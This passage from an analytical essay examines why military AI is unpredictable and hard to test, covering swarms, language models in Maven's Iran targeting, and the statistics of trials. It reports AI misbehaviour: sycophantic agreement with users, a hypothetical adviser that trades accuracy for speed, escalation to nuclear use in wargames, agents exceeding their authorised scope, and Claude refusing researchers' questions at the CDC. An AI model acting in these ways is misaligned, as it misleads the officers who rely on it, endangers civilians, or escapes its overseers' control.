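There is less public evidence about military swarms. In 2016 US Navy jets released 103 small Perdix drones over California, and the Pentagon later reported that the drones had made decisions collectively and adjusted their formation in flight. The drones behaved collectively as their designers wanted, but a successful demonstration is little evidence of how often a swarm does something else. CSIS found that Ukrainian swarming had not progressed beyond small-scale experiments. It is therefore reasonable to infer from other systems that an armed swarm could behave in a way nobody intended, but so far nobody has publicly documented this in combat.

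### When two automated systems meet

An army can test its own swarm as a whole, but it cannot test it in combination with the enemy's system. Kott and Stump predict that machines on a future battlefield will meet so many unfamiliar machines, including the enemy's, that they cannot rely on assumptions made in advance. They propose that each machine learn how the others behave during the operation. This might help a single machine, but it would also make that machine harder for everyone else to predict.

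Two simple programs can together produce a result that neither would produce alone, as a harmless civilian case shows. In 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen noticed that two Amazon sellers were each asking more than a million dollars for a textbook about flies. The first seller repeatedly reset its price to 0.9983 times the second's, and the second reset its price to about 1.27 times the first's. Each rule made some commercial sense, but together they raised the price by about 27% a round until it reached $23.7 million.

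Two armies could get into a similar loop. Suppose one side's software sends 1.2 drones to a border for every enemy drone it detects there, and the other side's sends 0.9. Each full round multiplies the number of drones by 1.2 × 0.9 = 1.08, so 10 drones become about 47 after 20 rounds. If the second side's software sent 0.8 instead, the multiplier would be 0.96 and the number would fall from 10 to about four. The first side cannot tell which will happen from its own ratio alone. It could cap the number of drones the software may send without a person's approval, which would stop the growth whatever the enemy does.

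It is still conjecture how opposing automated weapons would adapt to each other. Both sides in Ukraine do adapt to each other's systems, but people mostly make those changes, over weeks. Some systems already react automatically. The Vector reconnaissance drone, for example, looks for another radio frequency when an enemy jams the one it is using. If the jammer also follows the drone to the new frequency automatically, the result depends on both programs, and the drone's makers can test only against their guess at how the jammer works.

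Capturing the enemy's equipment would improve that guess. CSIS reports that an enemy can copy a drone's hardware within weeks, but that Ukrainian developers encrypt the AI software to make it much harder to copy. Even a successful copy would contain only the captured drone's version of the software, which the next update might replace within a month.

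## What do language models add to the uncertainty?

Developers first train a language model on an enormous amount of writing to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word, and then train it further to follow instructions. The model answers a question by picking a token, adding it to the text and repeating. A recognition model takes in an image and returns a label from a fixed list, but a language model can take in and return almost any text, so testers have far more to cover. If an officer's request has ten places where two wordings would be equally natural, it can be written in 1,024 ways, and the answer may depend on which one the officer types.

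Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024), in *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, warned about this breadth. A tool that only works out what an observer can see from a given spot is easier to check because its job is narrow. Some companies were demonstrating something like an all-purpose "battle buddy" that could identify enemy units, analyse intelligence, propose courses of action and send commands to vehicles. Officers are likely to try such a system on tasks it hasn't been tested for, especially because chatting with it in ordinary language encourages them to think of it as a companion.

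### Language models in the war with Iran

Maven's language-model tools run on a Palantir platform, and in early 2026 they used Claude, a model made by the American company Anthropic. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* relies partly on unpublished Palantir papers to describe tools for asking questions about uploaded documents and for building assistants. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven, told Manson on the record that language models help analysts interpret an enemy's intent, develop courses of action and find patterns in thousands of image detections. The claim that language models make targeting five times faster comes from an anonymous official.

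The United States and Israel began striking Iran on 28 February 2026. *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026) quotes a Wall Street Journal report that US Central Command had used Claude for "intelligence assessments, target identification and simulating battle scenarios". Two unnamed sources told the Washington Post that Maven and Claude had generated hundreds of possible targets, with coordinates and a ranking by importance. Anthropic and Palantir declined to comment and the Pentagon did not immediately respond, according to *US used AI-powered system to identify targets in Iran* (Anews, 2026), which relays the Post's story.

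These accounts do not separate what Claude did from what the rest of Maven did. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) argues that Claude is an add-on. Citing Shashank Joshi of The Economist, it describes Claude as a sophisticated interface that helps coordinate Maven's other models and does not recommend targets directly. That description is also an outsider's reconstruction. Even an interface can affect what gets attacked, for example by omitting a warning from its summary of a target file. The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war* cites a Guardian report that Maven also uses automated reasoning to evaluate the legal grounds for a strike, but it is unclear whether a language model does this.

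Official statements mostly concern Maven as a whole. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, told a Palantir conference in March how Maven had combined intelligence during the campaign. In June he stated under oath that the military also uses a version of Grok, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, within Maven. Oman Observer's *Elon Musk's AI tool Grok was used in strikes against Iran* takes his declaration to credit Maven with enabling strikes on 2,000 targets in 96 hours, while Common Dreams takes it to credit Grok itself.

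Maven is the more likely reading because Claude was Maven's language model when the war began. The government also had a reason to stress how much the military needs xAI. The government submitted the declaration to defend gas turbines at an xAI facility against an environmental lawsuit, according to eWeek's *Elon Musk's Grok AI Helped Direct 2,000 US Strikes in Iran*.

Early in the campaign, a missile hit a girls' school in Minab, killing 175 people by Defense One's count. The Pentagon's preliminary investigation found that the building had once belonged to the military base next door. It was fenced off between 2013 and 2016, and the Defense Intelligence Agency apparently missed the change. No public evidence connects a language model to this error, but a model that drew on the same database would have worked from the same outdated entry.

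The model inside Maven may since have changed. Harris and Cho report in *US Federal Government And Anthropic* that by May the Pentagon had agreed to use AI from eight other companies on classified systems. In November its technology chief, Emil Michael, told CNBC that the Pentagon was not using Claude "for sort of war activities", according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Replacing one language model with another is a much bigger change than an ordinary update, so what officers learned about Claude's mistakes may not apply to its successor.

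### Invented facts

A language model can produce a false name, date or grid reference as fluently as a true one. Grammar follows patterns that a model can learn from millions of examples, but those patterns don't show which battalion occupied a certain village last Tuesday. Unless that fact is in the model's training data or in a document it can access, its answer will be either a guess or a statement that it lacks the information.

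Common tests reward guessing. If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns none, a guess with a 20% chance of being right is worth 0.2 points on average and "I don't know" is worth nothing. If a wrong answer costs $k$ points, guessing pays only when the chance of being right, $p$, satisfies

$$p>\frac{k}{1+k}$$

With a penalty of three points, the model should answer only when it is more than 75% sure.

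OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's models on a set of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered 24% correctly and 75% incorrectly, and declined to answer 1%. The newer model, a small version of GPT-5, answered 22% correctly and 26% incorrectly, and declined to answer 52%. A buyer who looked only at the share of correct answers would have picked o4-mini, even though it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers.

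OpenAI's figures come from deliberately difficult questions that the models had to answer from memory. An advisory model that can search intelligence files should invent less. It could still misread a file or make up information missing from it, and an officer would have to open the file to catch the error.

### An urgent question

Kwik's second hypothetical case concerns a targeting adviser, a language model with a chat window that helps officers analyse targets. After a month of use, a campaign group reports that many of the approved targets were civilian. The system had done well in tests and earlier deployments, but the officers were under pressure and wrote their requests in an urgent tone. The model treated urgency as an instruction to put speed before accuracy, which its engineers did not know it did.

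A language model's accuracy can depend on the layout of a prompt, even when the meaning stays the same. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) changed only the layout of questions, such as spacing, capital letters and punctuation between items. The accuracy of one model, LLaMA-2-13B, varied by up to 76 percentage points on the same task. This was the largest gap they found, and the model is small and now very old. Current models are probably much less sensitive to layout.

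Better models may not solve Kwik's problem, however, because a user's urgency is relevant information, and developers want a model to react when a user writes that there are two minutes left. The adviser's mistake was to infer a wish that the officers did not have. A model that makes this mistake could plausibly write out less reasoning before it answers and skip a check. Suppose 50 of 500 proposed targets are civilian, and a thorough check catches 90% of them but a hurried one only 60%. The number missed then rises from five to 20, and each answer may be worded as confidently as before.

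Kwik acknowledges that testers might have found the fault by simulating a high-stress operation. But people who know they are in an exercise may not write the way frightened or exhausted officers do. Anyone who suspects that urgency is the cause can easily check by submitting the same target files in a calm tone and an urgent one, but the officers in his case had no reason to suspect it.

### Agreeing with the user

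Kwik calls the adviser's fault "sycophancy", but the term more often means that a model tells users what they seem to want to hear. The adviser's fault is different, because the officers never hinted at which answer they preferred. Sycophancy in the usual sense comes at least partly from training, because developers adjust models towards answers that people rate highly, and people tend to like answers that agree with them.

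Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) measured language models' tendency to agree with users in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. After a model had answered a question correctly, they told it they didn't think that was right and asked if it was sure. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of the questions. Newer models show this tendency in subtler forms. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, tested 11 models on personal dilemmas and found that they endorsed what users had done about 50% more often than people did. Neither experiment involved military advice.

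An agreeable adviser is a poor second opinion. Suppose an officer thinks there is a 60% chance that a building is a command post. An independent adviser says "yes" to 80% of real command posts and 20% of other buildings. If it says "yes" here, the chance rises to

$$\frac{0.6\times0.8}{0.6\times0.8+0.4\times0.2}\approx0.86$$

If the adviser has picked up the officer's view from the question, it might say "yes" to 95% of real command posts and 80% of other buildings. Its "yes" then raises the chance that the building is a command post only to 64%. The officer sees the same "yes" whether or not the adviser has picked up that view, and cannot tell how much weight to give it without knowing how often the adviser says "yes" to each kind of building.

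### The same question twice

Most chat systems choose each token partly at random. The program divides the model's raw values by a setting called the temperature, converts the results into probabilities with the same formula that produces a recognition model's scores, and then draws a token. A higher temperature gives less likely tokens a better chance. Suppose the next word will be "military" or "civilian", with raw values of 1 and 0. At a temperature of 1, the program writes "military" 73% of the time. If three officers ask the same question separately, the chance that they all get the same answer is 41%. At a temperature close to zero, the program writes "military" almost every time. This makes its answers more consistent but does not make them more accurate.

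In practice, even a temperature of zero does not always give identical answers. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Horace He and colleagues (2025) asked a model the same question about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The server had processed the question alongside varying numbers of other people's requests, which changed the order in which it added numbers. Because computers round numbers, a different order can give a slightly different sum, which can change which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks. After the team rewrote the relevant code, all 1,000 answers were the same.

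Both versions of Feynman's birthplace are true, so the difference was harmless. But when a model advising on a target gives two answers nearly equal probability, how busy the server is could determine which one it produces. Investigators who repeat an officer's question later may get a different answer, so they need a stored copy of the original. Any reasoning the model wrote down may not reflect how it reached that answer.

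### Simulated crises

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), by Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, tested how five language models would run imaginary countries. In each game, one model played all eight countries for 14 turns. Each country could choose from 27 kinds of action, ranging from talks to a nuclear strike. All five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases a country used nuclear weapons. GPT-4-Base, which had not had the usual extra training to follow instructions safely, behaved worst.

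Two other studies from 2024 compared the models' choices with people's and tested how stable the models' choices were. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues gave a fictional crisis between the United States and China to more than 100 national security experts and to language models. The experts and models made similar choices overall but differed considerably on individual actions. Telling a model that its players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths did not significantly change its choices. In *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth asked five models for written recommendations. All five gave substantively different answers when asked again. For most of them, rephrasing the question without changing its meaning could alter the advice more than random sampling did.

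These models are long out of date. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, all from 2025, play opposing leaders in 21 nuclear crisis games. The models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, though all-out nuclear attack was rare, and no model ever gave in to its opponent. GPT-5.2 was much more restrained in open-ended games than in games with a deadline. The deadline was a rule of the game, so reacting to it may have been sensible, unlike the targeting adviser's reaction to an urgent tone.

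Payne used a different game with different players and options, so his figure does not show that models became more warlike after 2024. It is also a poor estimate of how often a model used as an adviser would recommend a nuclear strike. The models in his game were deciding for a country, while an adviser answers questions from people who can ignore it. A model may also treat the game as fiction, in which escalation makes a more interesting story than a crisis that ends quietly. There is no agreed right answer to a crisis, so a choice that looks aggressive is not necessarily an error.

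The games are better evidence about how stable a model's advice is. If a change of phrasing alters that advice in a simulated crisis, an army has little reason to assume it would be stable in a real one. The games can also reveal unexpected tendencies, such as GPT-5.2's response to deadlines, and testers can then look for these tendencies in the tasks that officers give the model.

### Do new abilities appear without warning?

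Kwik also argues that as language models get larger, they can develop abilities and unwanted behaviours that nobody predicted. He quotes Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) on "sharp and unpredictable changes in model outputs", but they use that phrase in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* to define the claim they dispute. They argue that much of the apparent jump in ability comes from how researchers score the models' answers.

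Suppose a model has to copy a ten-digit grid reference and gets each digit right with probability $p$, independently. It then gets the whole reference right with probability $p^{10}$. As larger models raise $p$ from 50% to 80% to 95%, the average number of correct digits rises steadily from 5 to 8 to 9.5, but the share of entirely correct references rises from 0.1% to 11% to 60%, which looks like a sudden new ability. Schaeffer and colleagues found that over 92% of the reported jumps on one large collection of tasks occurred under two scoring rules that were all-or-nothing or similarly abrupt.

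This weakens Kwik's argument but doesn't refute it. An artillery crew needs all ten digits to be right, so the abrupt measure is the one that matters to them, and the smooth one helps only if someone tracks it. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, also found that performance on some tasks was no better than guessing until a model's training loss fell below a threshold, even with smooth scoring.

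The example of the targeting adviser does not depend on this dispute. An army fields a model of one size, and testers can miss a habit in that model whether the habit developed gradually or suddenly as developers built larger versions. Sudden jumps matter more when the army replaces the model with a bigger one and assumes that the old test results still roughly apply.

### What Anthropic and the Pentagon said about reliability

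In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. It defended the latter mainly on grounds of reliability, stating that today's leading models are not "reliable enough to be used in fully autonomous weapons", as Harris and Cho quote it, and that such use would endanger American troops and civilians. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that the proposed limits came from knowledge of the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

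Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth did not dispute this at their meeting in February. According to an account the court treats as undisputed, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". He added that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the Pentagon. Days later the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply chain risk.

On reliability, the Pentagon argued that Claude might refuse to cooperate during an operation and cost lives. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the Pentagon's evidence included Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency. The district court's order describes refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, not the one for national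 security users. Anthropic then worked with the government to fix the problem.

The courts reached different results under different laws. In August the district court ruled for Anthropic, noting the government's concession that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" model. In September an appeals court upheld a second designation by two votes to one. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that Claude posed a security risk. Neither court had to determine how often Claude gets a target wrong, and neither side appears to have published such a figure.

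Both concerns can apply to the same model. A refusal is obvious, so an officer with time can ask someone else, though a crew under missile attack may not have that time. A wrong answer is harder to notice because it can look right. Anthropic's concern is greatest where no person checks each step, and developers reported in 2026 that their advanced agents did not reliably stay within the scope their users had authorised. The Pentagon can avoid Claude's refusals by buying from a company with fewer restrictions, but given what it has conceded about "black box" models, it has no particular reason to expect fewer wrong answers.

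## How much can testing establish before use?

To find out how often a system gets a target wrong, testers have to run it many times and count the errors. Even if they count none, the true error rate may be above zero, and they can calculate how high it might be.

### What a clean record proves

If a system fails with probability $p$ in each trial, and the trials are independent, it gets through $n$ trials without a failure with probability $(1-p)^n$. The usual upper bound on the failure rate is the value of $p$ for which this probability is 5%:

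$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

If a system completes n trials without a failure, testers can say with 95% confidence that its true failure rate is below about 3/n. The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded up slightly. After 300 trials without a failure, the bound is 1%, and a bound of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials. The 95% confidence means that if the true rate were above the bound, testers would have had at least a 95% chance of seeing a failure.

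| Trials | Upper bound after no failures | Upper bound after one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 14.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.16% |
| 30,000 | 0.010% | 0.016% |

Strictly speaking, the count of trials starts again whenever engineers retrain the model. A force that releases an update every 21 days would have to run about 1,400 trials a day to support a bound of 1 in 10,000 for each version.

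A system that meets the required limit can easily fail such a test. If the limit is 1% and the system's true failure rate is 0.5%, it has a 22% chance of getting through 300 trials without a failure. To pass nine times out of ten, it would need a true failure rate of about 1 in 2,850. If testers allow one failure, they need about 475 trials to support the same 1% bound.

Browne and Bailey expect that an AI system may need thousands of simulated sorties or test cases. If it completes 3,000 trials without a failure, testers can be 95% confident that its failure rate is no higher than about 0.1%. That limit may be excellent for a drone that flies once a day, but at the 1,000 recommendations an hour that an official claimed for Maven, it could mean an error every hour. Makers of self-driving cars have the same problem. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated that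 such cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their fatality rate is no higher than that of human drivers.

### Which conditions the record covers

The bound assumes that each trial is a random draw from the conditions in which the system will work. Suppose testers run all 300 trials in clear weather, but a share $q$ of real missions will take place in fog. The model could fail every time in fog, so the bound on its overall failure rate is

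$$(1-q)\,\frac{3}{n}+q$$

If 10% of missions are in fog, the bound is 10.9%, and no number of trials in clear weather can bring it below 10%. A change in conditions can reduce accuracy in practice, as it did when landmine detectors moved from Italy to the United States.

The trials must also be independent, and images from the same flight are not. In the extreme case, a model gets either all the images from a flight right or all of them wrong. Testers with 300 images from ten flights would then have only ten trials, and the bound would be 26%.

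Testers might instead try to cover every situation. Suppose they list eight conditions: time of day, weather, ground cover, camera angle, distance, type of vehicle, concealment and speed. With four levels of each, there are $4^8=65{,}536$ combinations. Trying each combination once, at one trial a minute, day and night, would take about 45 days. To support a 1% bound for each combination, they would need 300 trials of each, or nearly 20 million in total, which would take 37 years.

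If 300 trials are drawn at random from real use, with no failures, they support a bound of 1% on the overall failure rate, however many combinations of conditions exist. But the remaining failures may all fall in the same few combinations. If all 65,536 combinations are equally common, a model that always fails in 655 of them has an overall failure rate just under 1%. A platoon stationed where one of those 655 prevails would see the model fail constantly, and an enemy could create such conditions on purpose.

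A smaller plan covers every pair of levels, such as fog with a steep camera angle. There are 448 such pairs, and each trial includes 28 of them, so a few dozen well-chosen trials are enough. Kwik's drone fails on a pair, a certain cloth seen from a certain angle. A pairwise plan could have caught the error, but only if testers had listed the cloth's pattern as a condition and divided the angles finely enough. The plan can also miss a fault that requires three conditions at once. Any three conditions have 64 combinations, and 30 trials can include at most 30 of them. Kapusta and colleagues acknowledge that testing can require more data than anyone can feasibly collect, so testers may not cover even all the conditions they foresee.

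### When every copy has the same fault

Suppose an army flies 500 drones a day, and each has a 1% chance of misreading a target. On average, five will do so each day. If the errors are independent, the army would see more than 15 in a day less than once in 30 years. But if all the drones run the same model and meet the same conditions, there may be no errors on 99 days out of 100 and 500 on the other, which still averages five a day. An army that had prepared for only a handful of errors at a time would not be ready for 500.

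A second drone is also a poor check on the first if it has the same model. If each is wrong with probability $p$, and their errors have correlation $\rho$, the probability that both are wrong is

$$p^2+\rho\,p(1-p)$$

If two drones are each wrong with probability $p$ = 1% and their errors are uncorrelated, both are wrong once in 10,000 cases. With a correlation of 0.5, both are wrong about once in 200 cases. With perfect correlation, both are wrong once in 100 cases, so the second drone adds nothing. Its camera may see the target from another side, which should lower the correlation somewhat.

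For the same reason, testers cannot get more evidence about a model just by flying more copies of it. If 30 drones fly together over the same field ten times, the 300 flights may amount to only ten trials of the model. They are a much better test of the motors, because motors can wear out at different times.

### Simulation and the search for failures

Simulation lets testers run thousands of trials overnight, and it can model an entire aircraft. In December 2022, AI pilots trained in simulation flew a modified F-16 in DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme. The team reported no major problems but found some differences from the simulated results. This is encouraging, but 30,000 simulated flights without a failure would bound the failure rate only inside the simulator. Testers need real flights to learn how well the simulator matches the world.

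Testers can simulate dangerous situations far more often than they occur in reality, then correct the results for the difference. If icy roads appear 100 times more often in the simulation than in reality, testers count each failure on ice as one hundredth of a failure. Feng, Liu and colleagues reported in 2023 that a method of this kind could evaluate self-driving cars 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than ordinary simulation. The correction requires knowing how often each dangerous situation really occurs. Traffic researchers have large records of ordinary driving, but an army preparing for a new war has nothing similar.

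A targeted search looks for failures instead of trying to measure their rate. After each simulated run, a program changes the conditions to bring the system closer to failing, for example by making two aircraft pass nearer to each other. Mykel Kochenderfer's group at Stanford and its partners used such a search on prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of possible collisions, and found simulated encounters that ended in near-collisions. The search needs only the system's inputs and outputs, so the size of the model hardly matters as long as each run is quick. But 1,000 searches without a failure do not support an upper bound of 0.3% on the failure rate, because they are not random samples of real use, and a different search might find a failure on its first attempt.

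In red-teaming, people search for ways to make a system fail. They can try things that no simulator includes, such as a new kind of decoy or a false message, and they have broken most of the published defences they studied closely. The National Academies wanted the Air Force's red teams and testers to work closely together, so that testers could turn each discovered attack into a regular test. Organisational boundaries can hinder this work. Kapusta and colleagues describe a security team that looks only for familiar software flaws and a safety board that checks only a robot's mechanical parts. Both could approve the robot even though a patch in front of its camera would make it swerve.

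### Proof instead of trials

Formal verification replaces trials with a mathematical proof that covers every input in a stated range. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues applied it to ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small neural networks that advise uncrewed aircraft on how to avoid collisions. Each network takes five numbers as input, such as the distance and speed of the other aircraft, and has 300 internal units and about 13,000 weights.

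Each unit in the network either passes on its value or outputs zero. A network with 300 units therefore has up to $2^{300}$ patterns of active and inactive units, but within any one pattern the network is a linear formula. A program called Reluplex ruled out huge numbers of patterns at a time. It proved that most of the networks would never report "clear of conflict" when another aircraft was straight ahead and approaching, within set ranges of distance and speed. For some other properties it found counterexamples, which are as useful to an engineer as proofs.

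Newer programs can handle image networks with millions of weights, but they usually prove much less about them, such as the resistance to small changes that certified defences guarantee. To prove that a detector never mistakes a school bus for a tank, engineers would first need a mathematical definition of all images that show a school bus. Nobody has such a definition, and if it existed, there would be little need for a learned model. ACAS Xu avoids this difficulty because its inputs are already distances, angles and speeds.

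### Finding patterns in the errors

Once a test has produced some errors, engineers still have to work out what the failed images have in common, usually by looking through them one by one. Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, tried to speed this up with vision-language models, which train on images and text together. Their method, developed at the Dutch research institute TNO, has five steps:

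1. Run the classifier on the test images and note which ones it gets wrong.
2. Have a vision-language model turn each image into a list of numbers, so that images with similar content get similar lists.
3. Subtract the average list for each type of object, so that what remains mostly describes the surroundings.
4. Group images whose remaining lists are similar.
5. Show a second model, GPT-5 mini, ten images from each group and ask for five words that describe what they share.

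A group with many errors then suggests a weakness, and the five words suggest a cause. The team first tried the method on a classifier of dog breeds that was right on 90% of 887 test images. It found nine groups, including puppies, dogs on furniture and dogs in snow, but left 53% of the images ungrouped. Accuracy was lowest, at 71%, in a group that the second model described as having cluttered backgrounds and blur, but that group had only 14 images and four errors. A classifier with a 10% error rate would make four or more errors on 14 images about 4% of the time, so one such result among nine groups could easily be chance.

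The second trial was more convincing. The researchers added artificial snow, rain, blur or black bars to the dog pictures, and accuracy fell to 38%. The method then sorted every picture into one of three groups, and the groups largely matched the kind of damage. Mild damage was enough for the method to put a picture in the right group.

The method did much less well on military vehicles. The team took 289 images from three public videos of the war in Ukraine. A classifier's accuracy on the three videos was 81%, 45% and 88%. The method mostly sorted the images by video. One group contained almost all the images from the video with the lowest accuracy, but its description, "silhouette, color, angle, background, lighting", didn't mention the poor picture quality. An engineer could have learned more by checking which video each error came from. When the team combined 2,197 military images from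 three collections, most of the 22 groups again contained images from only one collection.

Alblas and colleagues suspect that vision-language models were trained on too few military vehicles, and that the vehicles' surroundings vary too little. They also used the same model to classify the Ukrainian vehicles and to turn the images into lists of numbers, so it may have missed the same features in both tasks. They conclude that the method is not ready for fully automated use but could speed up the work in future. Even a perfect version could only group errors on images that testers already had.

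### American testing since 2023

In 2023 the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* recommended that the Air Force appoint a champion for AI testing with the authority, money and staff to develop new kinds of tests. According to the study, the Air Force's existing tests could catch many weaknesses, provided the weaknesses lowered performance during the trials. It also warned that performance can decline gradually after testing, for instance as dirt builds up on a sensor, and that an update to the sensor's software can change the data a model receives.

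The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, issued in January 2023, requires its central test office to determine whether there is "sufficient confidence that the probability and consequences of failures have been minimized" in the autonomous weapons it oversees, including when an enemy interferes. The passage gives no figure for either the confidence or the probability, so testers can't tell from it whether 300 trials are enough or 30,000 are needed.

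There was doubt about whether the Pentagon could test AI adequately even before it ordered cuts to its test office. CNAS's *Safe and Effective*, a think-tank report from March 2025, called rigorous testing methods more critical than ever. Retired Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, the Pentagon's first AI chief, said that the Pentagon "is not well postured yet" to test AI or other software that needs continuous updates, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics*. In May 2025, the Pentagon ordered the test office to cut its staff by nearly 74% and its budget by 80%.

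Two former heads of that office, Schmidt and Guertin (2025), objected to the cuts in *The Pentagon's Software Revolution and Its Testing Dilemma*, warning of "shiny new tools that fail when it matters most". They were defending their old office, but the timing supports them, since the Navy had just shown it could update combat software during a deployment, and each update needs new tests. The size of the cuts doesn't show how many trials the forces lost, because the services run most trials themselves and the office mainly oversees them.

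Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, counts testing among the barriers that slow the use of military AI but wants the Pentagon to modernise it, not eliminate it. He recommends spending more on red teams and test environments. Testing is expensive, and he cites a RAND estimate that it takes 21% of development costs for fixed-wing aircraft and 15% for guided weapons. His examples also show how testing can go wrong:

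- The Switchblade, an exploding drone, had only limited early testing and was not ready for the jamming it met in Ukraine.
- The Fire Scout, an uncrewed Navy helicopter, spent six years in development and assessment after its first flight. A year after its clearance, accidents grounded the fleet for months.

Ukraine has cut its approval time for uncrewed systems from one or two years to as little as two weeks, and in effect finishes testing them at the front. A soldier told Steckler that if something goes wrong, "we simply stop using it". This approach makes sense for a cheap piloted drone, because a failure usually means losing only the drone. A system that selects its own targets can attack the wrong one, and soldiers can stop using it only after they notice the mistake.

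Directive 3000.09 stayed in force after the change of administration but was due for an update by September 2026. Whatever the new wording, a smaller office will find it harder to judge whether a contractor's 30,000 simulated flights show how a system will perform in use.

### The Navy's drone boats

The Wall Street Journal's *‘We Do Fail … a Lot’* (2025), excerpted in Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*, describes a US Navy attempt to launch 30 drone boats in May 2025. Boats rejected their inputs and automatically idled, becoming a hazard to other vessels, and personnel spent the night towing them to shore. The boats used Lattice, autonomy software from the defence company Anduril. Four sailors warned of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" unless the software configuration was corrected and vetted immediately.

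More than a dozen of the 30 boats idled, according to The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches*. If each boat had an independent 10% chance of idling, more than a dozen would idle on about one night in 400,000. A shared cause is far more likely, and the sailors' warning suggests it was the configuration. That is an ordinary software fault, so identical copies can fail together even when no learned model is involved. Idling after a bad input may even have been a deliberate safety rule, which would be sensible for a single boat in open water.

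Reuters reported two other accidents that summer. In one, a drone boat suddenly accelerated while being towed and capsized the support boat towing it, throwing the captain into the water. In the other, during a July test off California, one drone boat stalled. While officials were trying to fix a software glitch, another hit it, vaulted over its deck and landed back in the water. A person with direct knowledge blamed both accidents on software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' own systems and external autonomy software. That explanation comes from a single anonymous source, and the Navy and the two boat makers declined to comment.

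The OECD's *US Navy's Autonomous Drone Fleet Faces AI Failures and Accidents During Testing* (2025), an AI-incident database entry with an AI-generated summary, attributes both accidents to malfunctions of AI systems. That is accurate if any self-steering boat counts as an AI system. But the public accounts don't indicate that a learned model misread an image or a radar echo, so the accidents are poor evidence of how such models fail.

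Investigators could separate the two kinds of fault by replaying a boat's recorded data. If one program sent a message that another rejected, the logs should show it, and engineers can correct the code. If a learned model labelled a stalled boat as open water, the code may have worked as intended, and engineers would have to find out which other boats the model misses and in what lighting. The July collision could involve either kind of fault. The accounts do not explain why the moving boat failed to avoid the stalled one, or whether it was using a learned model to look for obstacles.

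The two kinds of fault also need different amounts of testing after a repair. According to Defence Industry Europe's *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*, routine checks on another Anduril drone, the Altius, revealed a software fault that made its launch tube recoil dangerously. Engineers identified and fixed the fault, and the drone flew two days later. One good launch is reasonable evidence that the repair worked, because the engineers knew the cause. If they had instead retrained a detector that had missed a boat, one correct detection would be weak evidence that it would detect the next boat.

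Lattice has since performed better at sea. Anduril and the South Korean shipbuilder HD Hyundai reported a successful demonstration for the US Navy near Long Beach, in which a 368-ton vessel steered itself, took on new missions and responded to system failures. The demonstration lasted about 3.5 hours, according to The Maritime Executive's *HD Hyundai and Anduril Demonstrate Autonomous Vessel for US Navy*. Even if no unplanned failures occurred, the same 95% calculation, applied to hours instead of trials, rules out only average rates above one failure every 70 minutes.

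## Could better technology remove the uncertainty?

Engineers keep improving both the models and the tests, which still miss some failures, but Kwik thinks that no such improvement will remove all the uncertainty. An army can reduce some of it, for example by freezing a model's weights, but he traces much of the rest to machine learning itself and to the battlefield. He writes that these sources "cannot be removed" short of not using the system at all.

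He does not set out his argument in numbered steps, but it comes down to four premises:

1. Nobody can list every input that a battlefield will produce, or keep the unlisted ones out.
2. Nobody can work out, by inspecting a learned model, what it will do with inputs that testers did not try.
3. An enemy looks for inputs on which the model fails.
4. Conditions change after the tests.

The conclusion is that an army will meet some failures that nobody could have foreseen when it deployed the system.

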